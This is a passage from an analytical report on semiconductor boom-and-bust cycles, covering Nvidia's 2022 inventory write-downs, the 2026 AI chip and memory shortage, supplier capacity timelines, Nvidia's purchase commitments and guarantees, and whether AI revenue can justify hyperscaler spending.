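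Nvidia's revenue fell by a similar proportion in both busts, but the charges in the second were more than three times as large relative to sales. One likely reason is that Nvidia had committed to buy far more future supply during the shortage. Its purchase obligations rose from $1.56 billion in autumn 2018, about half a quarter's revenue, to $9.59 billion in spring 2022, more than a full quarter's revenue.

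The 2022 charges covered both gaming chips and data-centre chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which companies used for AI. Nvidia linked much of the surplus to weaker demand in China than it had expected. It had overestimated demand for AI chips only months before that demand rose sharply.

Nvidia's revenue then recovered quickly. In May 2023, Nvidia (2023) forecast sales of $11.0 billion for the quarter to July, well above its previous peak five quarters earlier. The growth came from data centres, whose operators were buying chips to build and run AI systems after the success of ChatGPT. In January, gaming revenue had been only about half its peak. Without the AI boom, the recovery would probably have taken much longer, as it did after 2018.

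### What long-term contracts were worth

Nvidia also took charges when it no longer wanted all the supply it had promised to buy. Kress said in August 2022 that the charges came from long-term commitments Nvidia had made when components were very scarce (Nvidia, 2022). Of the $2.17 billion charged in fiscal 2023, $1.04 billion was for chips and parts already in stock and $1.13 billion was for purchases Nvidia had committed to but no longer expected to need. The charges included penalties for cancelling orders and for leaving suppliers' capacity unused.

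Nvidia's outstanding obligations fell from $9.59 billion in spring 2022 to $4.92 billion in January 2023, partly because it took delivery of many of the goods it had committed to buy. Its inventory grew from $3.16 billion to $5.16 billion, even after the write-downs. Some agreements also let Nvidia cancel or postpone supplies before it placed a firm order, usually at a cost.

An invented example shows how such a contract splits the loss. Suppose a customer has promised to buy 100 wafers at $10,000 each but needs only 60, and the contract sets a penalty of 30% for each wafer it doesn't take. If materials and other variable costs come to $1,500 a wafer, the results for the 40 unwanted wafers are:

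| | Customer takes the wafers | Customer pays the penalty | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $400,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Foundry receives, after variable costs | $340,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Wafers the foundry makes | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If the customer takes the wafers, the foundry is fully protected, but the customer is left with unsold stock. That stock can lose value quickly when a new generation of chips is due, as one was at Nvidia in 2022. If the customer pays the penalty instead, the foundry gets about a third of the income it expected and its machines stand idle.

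Long-term contracts therefore compensated suppliers, but they could not keep fabs full. Nvidia could afford to pay, unlike Qimonda in 2009, because it had $17 billion in cash and short-term investments in July 2022. Such contracts would be worth less if many customers got into financial trouble at the same time.

The contracts also didn't help Nvidia predict demand reliably. It spent much of 2022 reducing its commitments, then needed more supply within months. By the end of April 2023, its supply obligations were back up to $7.27 billion.

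### Shortages during the glut

Some chips were still scarce while others were piling up. In the quarter to July 2022, Nvidia took large charges for surplus stock, yet supply problems kept its data-centre sales below expectations. Micron's sales to carmakers set a record in fiscal 2023, even though its total revenue halved. TSMC's revenue from car chips rose 15% in 2023, while its revenue fell 8% for smartphone chips and 16% for consumer electronics chips.

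Spare capacity could not easily move to where it was needed, partly because a carmaker has to test a chip from a new source before using it in a vehicle. An industry-wide average can therefore look healthy when half the industry is short of capacity and the other half has too much.

### How much idle capacity AI used in 2023

The AI boom began in the middle of the glut but filled little of the empty capacity. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, was flat in 2023. Growth in AI chips only offset weaker sales of other processors in the category, such as those for personal computers and ordinary servers. TSMC shipped 20% fewer wafers in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, though its total revenue was the same.

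AI chips sell for high prices but use few wafers. One wafer has room for about 60 processors as large as Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, so two million of them would need about 33,000 wafers, ignoring defects. That is only about 1% of the 3.25-million-wafer drop in TSMC's yearly shipments. AI chips also needed advanced packaging, which idle wafer lines could not provide. TSMC's *2023 Annual Report* notes strong demand that year for the company's CoWoS packaging from several makers of AI chips.

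The memory business was similar. SK Hynix sold about five times as much of its latest HBM in 2023 as in 2022, but still made a loss for the year. Its HBM sales passed 1 trillion won for the first time, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Escapes Deficit with 'HBM Effect'*. Even if all of those sales came in the last quarter, they would have been only about 9% of the company's revenue for that quarter. In September 2023, Micron was still waiting for Nvidia to approve its newest HBM and expected its older production lines to remain partly idle well into 2024.

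Some spending on AI also replaced spending on other chips. Micron reported that data-centre operators were moving money from ordinary servers to more expensive AI servers, and expected the total number of servers sold in 2023 to fall for the first time since 2016. HBM was likely to use more of the spare capacity as its sales grew, because its newest version needed about twice as much silicon as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data.

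## AI chip and memory capacity being added in 2026

By 2026 a shortage had replaced the idle capacity of 2023. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, double that of a year earlier, and could have sold more. In August its customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling again in the fiscal year to January 2028, but NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) forecast growth of only about 70% because suppliers could not support more.

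Chipmakers are spending heavily to catch up, but much of the capacity they are paying for will not start production until 2027 to 2029.

### TSMC's slow start

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's accelerators and most rival ones, but it was slow to add capacity for them. Its capital expenditure fell in 2023 and 2024 and did not pass its 2022 level until 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (January plan) |
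|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 36.3 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 40.9 | 52–56 |
| Revenue ($ billion) | 75.9 | 69.3 | 90.1 | 122.4 | |
| Spending as a share of revenue | 48% | 44% | 33% | 33% | |

The cut in 2023 reflected a 21% fall in the number of wafers TSMC shipped that year. The further small cut in 2024 came despite a 30% rise in revenue, most of which came from more expensive wafers. TSMC shipped about 12.9 million wafers in 2024, still well below the roughly 15 million of 2022, so it had spare capacity on its older lines even while its newest ones were full. AI chip production was also limited more by CoWoS packaging than by wafers, and in April 2025 TSMC said it was working to double its CoWoS capacity within the year.

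TSMC also has a reason to build too little rather than too much. It bears the depreciation on any excess capacity. When capacity is short, its customers lose sales, but TSMC keeps most of their orders because few of them can take their most advanced designs elsewhere.

The low spending of 2023 and 2024 limits output in 2026 because a new fab takes two to three years to build. For the same reason, TSMC's 2026 budget will do little to ease the present shortage. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in January 2026 that the budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and was meant for 2028 and 2029. TSMC's second fab in Arizona was due to start volume production in the second half of 2027. Until then, TSMC can convert some machines from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre one. Wei also said he was very nervous about AI demand, since careless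 investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) ran short before ordinary DRAM did. In May 2024, SK Hynix said it had sold all the HBM it would make that year and almost all it would make in 2025. By late 2025, ordinary DRAM was scarce too.

The shortage spread because HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same supply of wafers. Suppose memory makers process 100 wafers, each of which can yield one unit of ordinary DRAM or half a unit of HBM. If they move 20 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, they gain 10 units of HBM, but phone and computer makers have to compete for 80 units of ordinary DRAM instead of 100. Memory makers had also started the boom with reduced capacity after their 2023 cuts.

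DRAM prices rise as sharply in a shortage as they fall in a glut. In February 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95% in one quarter. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. She blamed the shortage largely on the AI expansion.

In Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to October 2026, cost of sales was about $25.20 for every $100 of revenue. Nvidia forecast about $28.50 for the next quarter, an increase of 13%. The main cause was higher memory prices, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*, and Nvidia could not easily pass the increase on to customers whose orders it had already accepted. Nvidia's own higher prices take effect in the quarter that begins in February 2027.

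High prices can also reduce demand for memory. Nvidia reported that expensive memory was slowing sales of consumer PCs. 권 (2026) points out in *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져* that Nvidia could also put less HBM in some accelerators if the cost rose too far. Memory makers could then sell less HBM than they are building capacity for, even if Nvidia sold as many accelerators as planned.

### When the new memory fabs open

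The three large memory makers are all building new capacity. As of December 2025, Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, up from $13.8 billion the year before. In November 2025, Samsung decided to resume work on a fab at Pyeongtaek that it had paused in the last downturn. The table gives the dates the companies had announced by January 2026.

| New fab | Planned start |
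|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X at Cheongju, South Korea | 2026 |
| SK Hynix, first fab at Yongin, South Korea | clean room opens in early 2027 |
| Micron, first new fab in Idaho | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung, fifth fab at Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron, second new fab in Idaho | end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 or later |

A fab reaches full output well after it opens, because the owner installs machines in stages, each wafer takes months to process, and a buyer such as Nvidia has to approve new HBM before using it. The fabs that open in 2027 will probably supply most of their extra memory in 2028 or later.

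The companies' forecasts fit that timetable. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in November 2026 that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속* (권, 2026). Micron had already sold 75% of its 2027 output and was discussing 2028 with customers.

Mehrotra benefits if customers believe that forecast, since those who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts. Nvidia's forecast is slightly better evidence on memory, because Nvidia buys memory and a long shortage cuts its margins. But Nvidia also benefits when investors believe that only supply limits its growth. Both forecasts assume that demand holds up. The makers' timetables show how much capacity will arrive even if demand weakens.

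Chipmakers can still avoid adding some of that capacity. Fabs due in 2028 or later are the easiest to delay because their owners can put off buying the machines. Capacity due in 2027 is harder to stop because its owners will have already ordered much of the equipment.

### Who pays if the memory isn't needed

Memory makers are trying to pass some of the risk to their customers through long-term contracts. Samsung had signed such contracts with ten large customers by October 2026 and was negotiating with ten more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*. Samsung wants these contracts to cover 60 to 70% of its capacity in 2030. The customers include phone and car companies as well as AI companies, and some have asked for extensions far larger than Samsung expected.

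Micron has signed 26 contracts, many of them for five years, whereas its earlier long-term agreements lasted one year. Customers have backed the new contracts with $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments. The contracts are take-or-pay, so a customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it doesn't take it. That makes double ordering much riskier than it was in 2021, when a buyer could often cancel extra orders cheaply.

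A promise to buy a certain quantity doesn't protect a memory maker from the usual kind of glut, in which volumes keep growing while prices collapse. If a customer agrees to buy 100 units a year and the market price then falls from $10 to $4, the customer owes $400 a year under a contract that follows the market price, but $800 under one with a minimum price of $8. Only some of Micron's contracts set a fixed price or a price range.

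An interviewer asked Mehrotra what would happen if AI chip demand fell by 10 to 15% in 2029 and customers threatened to take their future business elsewhere unless Micron released them from their five-year contracts. Mehrotra said the obligations were strong and customers could not get out of them. But these contracts have not yet been through a downturn, and the threat would be serious from a customer as large as Nvidia. A supplier might accept a delay to keep the customer. If AI demand fell, the customer might also be short of money, as Qimonda was in 2009.

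### Packaging and substrates

Nvidia is also paying for capacity at smaller suppliers. In October 2026 it announced billion-dollar deals with six of them, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The deals cover chip testing, advanced packaging, optical parts that carry data between chips, and substrates, the small, densely wired boards that hold a processor and its memory.

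A second set of agreements followed in November. NVIDIA says that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all of the extra capacity by the third quarter of 2028. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* gives details of two packaging deals:

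- Amkor is expanding in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly $3 billion, which include prepayments from Nvidia.
- SPIL, a Taiwanese company, will add packaging lines reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029, with several billion dollars of Nvidia's money.

These suppliers probably would not expand as fast without Nvidia's money, because a production line reserved for one customer is worth little if that customer stops ordering. Nvidia's money reduces the supplier's loss in that case but doesn't eliminate it, since a supplier that also invested its own money still has to keep or scrap the plant.

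The expansions also finish at different times. Some of the new memory fabs open in 2027, while SPIL's expansion runs until mid-2029, so some of the new capacity could sit idle for a time even if demand is as strong as expected.

### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia's purchase commitments have grown much faster than its sales. The table compares the commitments with Nvidia's cost of sales because both are measured at what Nvidia pays its suppliers. The last column shows the commitments divided by four times the quarter's cost of sales.

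| End of quarter | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Cost of sales in the quarter ($ billion) | Years of cost of sales committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 17.0 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 24.1 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 29.2 | 3.3 |

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the latest total. These totals exclude Nvidia's guarantees and other support for its customers. Nvidia's purchase obligations equaled about 1.2 quarters of revenue in spring 2022, just before its last inventory bust, and 3.4 quarters in October 2026.

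The ratio looks less extreme if Nvidia grows as it expects. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion for the fiscal year to January 2027. If revenue then rose by 70% at Nvidia's expected profit margin, its cost of sales in the following year would be about $198 billion. The $390 billion of purchases it has promised to make would then cover about two years, compared with more than three at October's rate of sales. Nvidia is therefore relying on growth to use up these purchases.

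Part of the increase also reflects higher prices rather than more chips. If the price of memory doubles, a contract for the same quantity costs twice as much. Nvidia attributed the $111 billion increase between July and October mainly to multi-year memory contracts, although the total also covers other parts and manufacturing capacity.

NVIDIA (2026), the company's quarterly report for July, describes the commitments as mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities, for both current and future generations of its systems. It also shows when the $279 billion fell due:

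| Fiscal year ending in January | Due ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2027 (second half only) | 92 |
| 2028 | 87 |
| 2029 | 88 |
| 2030 | 6 |
| 2031 | 5 |
| 2032 and later | 1 |

About 96% of the total was due by January 2029. Several of the new fabs will have only just opened by then and will run for many years, so their owners will bear most of the risk in the 2030s. The memory contracts that Nvidia has signed since July may have pushed more of the total into later years.

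Under the July schedule, Nvidia could have handled a small shortfall in demand by placing fewer new orders instead of canceling existing ones. The amounts due by January 2028 came to $179 billion, while Nvidia's forecasts imply a cost of sales of about $264 billion over the same 18 months. Nvidia has probably lost much of that flexibility since then, because its commitments have grown by 40%. It may have less flexibility in memory than in other parts, since memory accounts for so much of what it has promised to buy.

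### What it would cost Nvidia to back out

As in 2022, Nvidia can cancel or postpone some purchases before it places a firm order, usually at a cost, but it does not say how much of the total these purchases make up. It warns in its list of risks that if demand differs from its expectations, "we may be unable to reduce these commitments".

Customers' advance payments covered little of this risk for Nvidia. In July 2026, Nvidia held $2.8 billion in short-term advances from customers, equal to 1% of its supply commitments. Customers' orders may also oblige them to buy, but collecting on an order is harder than keeping money already paid.

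The bust of 2022 gives a rough idea of the possible loss. Nvidia's $1.13 billion charge for purchases it no longer needed came to 12% of its peak obligations. The same share of $390 billion would be $46 billion. That is about 60% of Nvidia's $77.5 billion operating profit in the October quarter, so it could afford such a loss. A worse slump could produce a larger charge and would also cut the profits available to pay for it. Unsold stock would add to the loss, and Nvidia's inventories had already grown from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July.

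With commitments this large, dozens of suppliers are relying on the finances of one company, and on its forecast of demand.

### When the H20 orders vanished

Nvidia lost a large block of AI chip orders at short notice in April 2025, when the US government told it that it needed a licence to sell its H20 accelerator in China. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to comply with earlier US export limits. It reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase obligations, and said it would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

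Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next quarter. Its total revenue still rose 6% because other customers bought more.

Including other products, Nvidia took about $5.3 billion in charges for unwanted supply in the April quarter. About $3.0 billion of that was for goods it had promised to buy but had not yet received. That 57% share is close to the 52% in fiscal 2023, which suggests that the stock in a company's warehouse is a poor guide to how much it could lose.

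Nvidia had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion on the H20. The final figure was lower because it could reuse some of the materials in other products, for which demand was growing. That growth would also have helped its suppliers find other work for their machines. If demand for all AI chips fell at once, Nvidia and its suppliers would have far less other work to switch to.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell small numbers of a more powerful chip, the H200, to certain Chinese customers, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year.

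### What else the new capacity could make

TSMC's wafer lines are among the easiest to switch from AI chips to other products. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, uses TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes, which TSMC also uses to make processors for phones and computers. TSMC can start a different design on the same machines, although the first finished wafers take several months. Finding enough orders to replace the AI work would be harder. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brings in more than half of TSMC's revenue. If AI chips filled 30% of a line and phone chips 50%, phone chip orders would have to grow by 60% to fill the gap.

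Advanced packaging lines such as CoWoS are much less flexible, because few products other than AI accelerators need them. Substrate makers have more choice, because processors for PCs and ordinary servers also need substrates. But those substrates are usually smaller and simpler, and demand for them may not be growing. Kinsus and SPIL have also reserved their new capacity for Nvidia, so they might need its consent to serve other customers.

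HBM can be sold to another accelerator maker if that buyer has approved it and the buyer's chips use the same version. The machines that stack HBM have little other use, but the wafer lines that make its memory chips can go back to making ordinary DRAM, which has a very large market.

That switch would keep the memory fabs busy but spread the glut to ordinary DRAM. In the earlier example, makers moved 20 of their 100 wafers to HBM, leaving 80 units of ordinary DRAM. If AI demand disappeared and they moved those wafers back, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 25% before any new fab opened. A fall in orders for AI chips could therefore quickly make the price of memory for phones and computers collapse.

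## Demand for AI chips and who is paying for them

Most AI chips end up with hyperscalers, or with companies that rent data centres to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The final demand comes from the people and businesses that pay for AI services. When developers spend more on computing power than users pay them, investors and lenders can cover the difference. If users pay a developer $20 and investors add $80, the developer can rent $100 worth of computing power, and chip orders reflect the whole $100. Buyers can therefore place firm orders in good faith for far more chips than users' payments would support.

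### Hyperscaler spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their forecasts for the full year have risen since January.

| | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | October forecast for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
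| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–740 |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together. Other totals differ because they include different kinds of spending. In July, the data firm FactSet put hyperscaler spending in 2026 near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

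Only part of this money buys chips. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. Amazon's total includes spending on its retail business. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter.

Companies can also abandon a spending forecast much more easily than a contract, and hyperscalers paused their spending in 2018–19 with little warning. Google is now more tightly bound by contracts, with $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, about 4.6 times its planned capital expenditure for the year. These commitments run for several years and cover things besides chips, including energy.

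### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy

Hyperscalers are building much of their capacity for a few AI developers. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft and arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs.

These sums are very large for the companies that promised them. Spread over ten years, OpenAI's two contracts come to about $29 billion a year, while its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was a little over $20 billion. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.

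OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The lease covers up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, and the first 0.8 gigawatts should open by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The total capacity in such a deal is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the builders will order in the next year.

Adding these contracts to the hyperscalers' spending would also count the same demand more than once. When OpenAI signs a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft records future sales, raises its capital expenditure and orders chips from Nvidia, so three companies can report strong demand because of one promise by OpenAI.

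### What users are paying for

Cloud revenue is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled at Google Cloud and rose 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in the second quarter, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Amazon believes AWS, its cloud business, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

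Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of final demand because it includes spending funded by investors. A hospital that rents chips to run an AI model pays with money from its patients and insurers, but an AI developer may rent the same chips with money it has just raised from investors.

AI developers' own sales are a better test of demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by April 2026. Few companies of that size have grown so fast, and the growth is strong evidence that customers value the service. However, these annual figures are extrapolated from a short period, and customers on monthly plans or usage-based pricing can leave quickly.

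Some AI services don't yet earn enough to cover the cost of the computing power they use. Meta told investors that Muse, its new AI model, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse could then make a profit once its sales are large enough. If the savings came from better software, each answer would also need about a tenth as many chips, so use would have to grow about tenfold to keep the same chips busy.

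Wide adoption by ordinary businesses would be more reassuring than growth at a few technology companies. Terry Tsao, head of the industry association SEMI in Taiwan, points to growing use in medicine and in the design and manufacture of chips, according to Newtalk's *台積電侯永清：AI成長趨勢不變 未見客戶調整訂單或出貨* (2026). His examples show that demand has spread beyond AI developers, but not how much these users spend. Chip companies are also partly buying AI with profits from the AI boom, and those profits would shrink in a bust.

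### Rental prices and idle hours

If data centres had more chips than customers wanted, rental prices should fall before chip orders did, because owners can cut the price of idle machines at once. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting machines with Nvidia's H100 chips by up to 44%. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight of the slightly newer H200 chips by 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour (about $5 per chip).

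The increase is more informative than the cut, because a chip should rent for less as faster ones appear, even when there is no glut. If the rent on an ageing chip rises, buyers probably can't get enough new ones. But these are one company's list prices, and large customers negotiate their own.

Companies rarely publish how much their AI chips are used. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that it still had "demand that exceeds supply", which suggests that it had rented out nearly all of its AI chips. But some rented chips may be idle, because a customer that reserves chips for a year pays for them whether or not it uses them. A customer that leaves chips idle may reserve fewer the next time.

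The rent a chip's owner has to charge depends heavily on utilisation and on how long the chip stays useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and building, and another $7,000 a year to power and maintain. The table gives the rent the owner has to charge for each hour sold to earn a 10% return.

| | 90% of hours sold | 60% of hours sold |
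|---|---|---|
| Chip lasts six years | $2.34 | $3.52 |
| Chip lasts three years | $3.44 | $5.16 |

An owner who rents out an AI chip for 90% of its hours covers the running costs at about $0.89 an hour, so rents could fall close to that level in a glut.

### The revenue a year of AI spending must earn

The middle of the four companies' combined spending forecasts for 2026 is $730 billion. Amazon's spending outside AWS would account for about $77 billion of that if its third-quarter share is typical, and some of the rest goes on ordinary servers. That leaves perhaps $600 billion for AI. If the split matches Google's, $390 billion of this buys servers and networking equipment and $210 billion buys data centres.

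Google expects servers to last six years and data centres between seven and 40. To recover a cost *K* over *n* years with a return of *r*, the owner needs a yearly payment of

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a 10% cost of capital, the servers need $89.5 billion a year for six years. The buildings, if they last 20 years, need $24.7 billion. The total is about $114 billion. If the owner keeps 60% of its revenue after paying for power, staff and other running costs, it needs $114 billion / 0.6, or about $190 billion of revenue a year. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

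| Life of servers | Share of revenue left after running costs | Cost of capital | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 60% | 10% | $190 billion |
| 6 years | 60% | 15% | $230 billion |
| 4 years | 60% | 10% | $250 billion |
| 6 years | 40% | 10% | $290 billion |
| 3 years | 60% | 10% | $300 billion |
| 4 years | 40% | 10% | $370 billion |

The servers' useful life is the hardest of these to judge. A chip may work for six years but become uneconomic sooner, especially where power is scarce. An owner that can't get more electricity may do better to replace a working chip with a newer one that does several times as much work with the same power.

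Cloud revenue has so far roughly kept up with earlier spending. Google Cloud's revenue was $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so doubling it added about $61 billion a year. Azure earned more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, so 48% growth added at least $36 billion. AWS had revenue of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so if it grew by 35%, it added another $46 billion. Together, the three added about $143 billion a year. If they would have grown by 15% without AI, perhaps $40 billion of this would have come anyway, which leaves about $100 billion from AI.

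Chips take months to install, so it makes sense to compare that growth with spending a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing at a rate of about $380 billion a year. To justify that spending, they needed about $100 billion of extra revenue on the assumptions in the first row of the table, about $130 billion if servers last only four years, and about $160 billion if servers last only three.

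The cloud businesses came close to covering their costs if servers last as long as Google estimates, but fell well short on a pessimistic estimate of server life. This calculation makes the result look worse by leaving out the value of chips that Google uses for its own search engine and advertising, and better by counting rent that AI developers paid with investors' money.

The comparison is much less favourable for final demand. Developers also have to pay staff, so if they spend 60% of their revenue on computing power, they need about $320 billion in annual sales to pay $190 billion in rent. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's in April 2026 add up to a little over $50 billion. The two developers don't have to earn the whole amount, because many other companies sell AI services and some of the benefit reaches hyperscalers as advertising revenue. But spending on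 this scale only makes sense if AI revenue is several times larger by 2027 or 2028. If the hyperscalers do invest a trillion dollars in 2027, they will need roughly $260 billion of cloud revenue a year on top of the $190 billion.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their building from the cash their businesses generated. But their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion.

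In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion and it spent $34.9 billion on capital investment, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. That left it $2.1 billion short, even though its revenue had grown by 26%.

Google was $9.1 billion short in the same quarter, partly because of a European fine and the cost of inventory for TPU systems it was selling. Growth is also slowing in the older businesses that pay for its data centres. Search revenue growth fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting the third-quarter figures.

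A trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would be about $270 billion more than in 2026, an increase of over four times the free cash flow the four companies have left. Unless their operating cash flow grows by roughly the difference between those two amounts, they will have to borrow, sell shares or persuade others to pay for the buildings. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that the company can fund its plan. The hyperscalers can probably borrow a lot, because most of their revenue still comes from businesses that don't depend on AI. But a company that borrows has to satisfy lenders as well as its own managers, and higher interest rates raise the revenue needed from each chip.

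Leasing data centres lets companies defer some of the cost. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion and start paying rent in 2028 and 2029, while its partners supply the other $33 billion. Google had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Much of this won't appear in capital expenditure until the buildings open, if at all, so capital expenditure understates what the companies have already agreed to pay.

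Newer companies have fewer funding options. Several designers of custom AI chips are raising money through convertible bonds, share sales and loans from groups of banks, according to *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026). A bad month in financial markets could lead these companies to order fewer chips even if their customers' interest in AI had not changed.

### Nvidia's support for its own customers

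Nvidia is helping to fund some of its customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of the deal in which Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing services from Microsoft. Some of Nvidia's investment may therefore come back to it as revenue. A sale funded this way is real, and the chips may be put to good use, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer spending its own earnings.

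Nvidia's largest commitment of this kind is for the first phase of the Ohio campus. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that in July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee, along with $350 billion to finance chips. The deal it signed in August is capped at $105 billion and differs in what it covers.

Nvidia now guarantees the future value of the buildings on an Ohio campus that SB Energy will build and own and OpenAI will rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Under the July proposal, Nvidia would have backed what OpenAI owed. If OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to pay Nvidia back.

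Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a value of $100 billion for the buildings OpenAI rents, OpenAI stops paying, and no other tenant will pay as much. If the buildings then sell for $70 billion, Nvidia pays the remaining $30 billion. It can claim that amount from OpenAI, but would recover little if OpenAI were insolvent.

In return, Nvidia is the only chip supplier for the 4.25-gigawatt first phase and has an option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

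This arrangement is safer for Nvidia than lending customers the money to buy its products, as Lucent did in the telecom boom. Nvidia keeps its cash unless OpenAI fails, and even then somebody could use a powered data centre in most circumstances. The full $105 billion is about four months of Nvidia's operating profit at its October 2026 rate. The danger is that SB Energy would struggle to find a tenant or buyer mainly during an AI slump, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling and its commitments to suppliers would be hardest to meet.

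The guarantee also makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow, so the campus may open sooner or be larger than it would have been otherwise. Some future orders for Nvidia's chips will therefore be partly due to Nvidia taking on the risk, and they aren't independent evidence of demand for AI chips.

### Chips with nowhere to run

A buyer with plenty of money and customers can still have no use for more chips if its data centre isn't ready. If the building or grid connection is late, the buyer would do better to postpone delivery than to store the chips. Suppose a company has bought 100,000 chips for $4 billion and they spend six months in a warehouse. If the chips have a useful life of six years, the company loses a twelfth of their value, or about $333 million. At a 10% cost of capital, tying up the money costs another $200 million.

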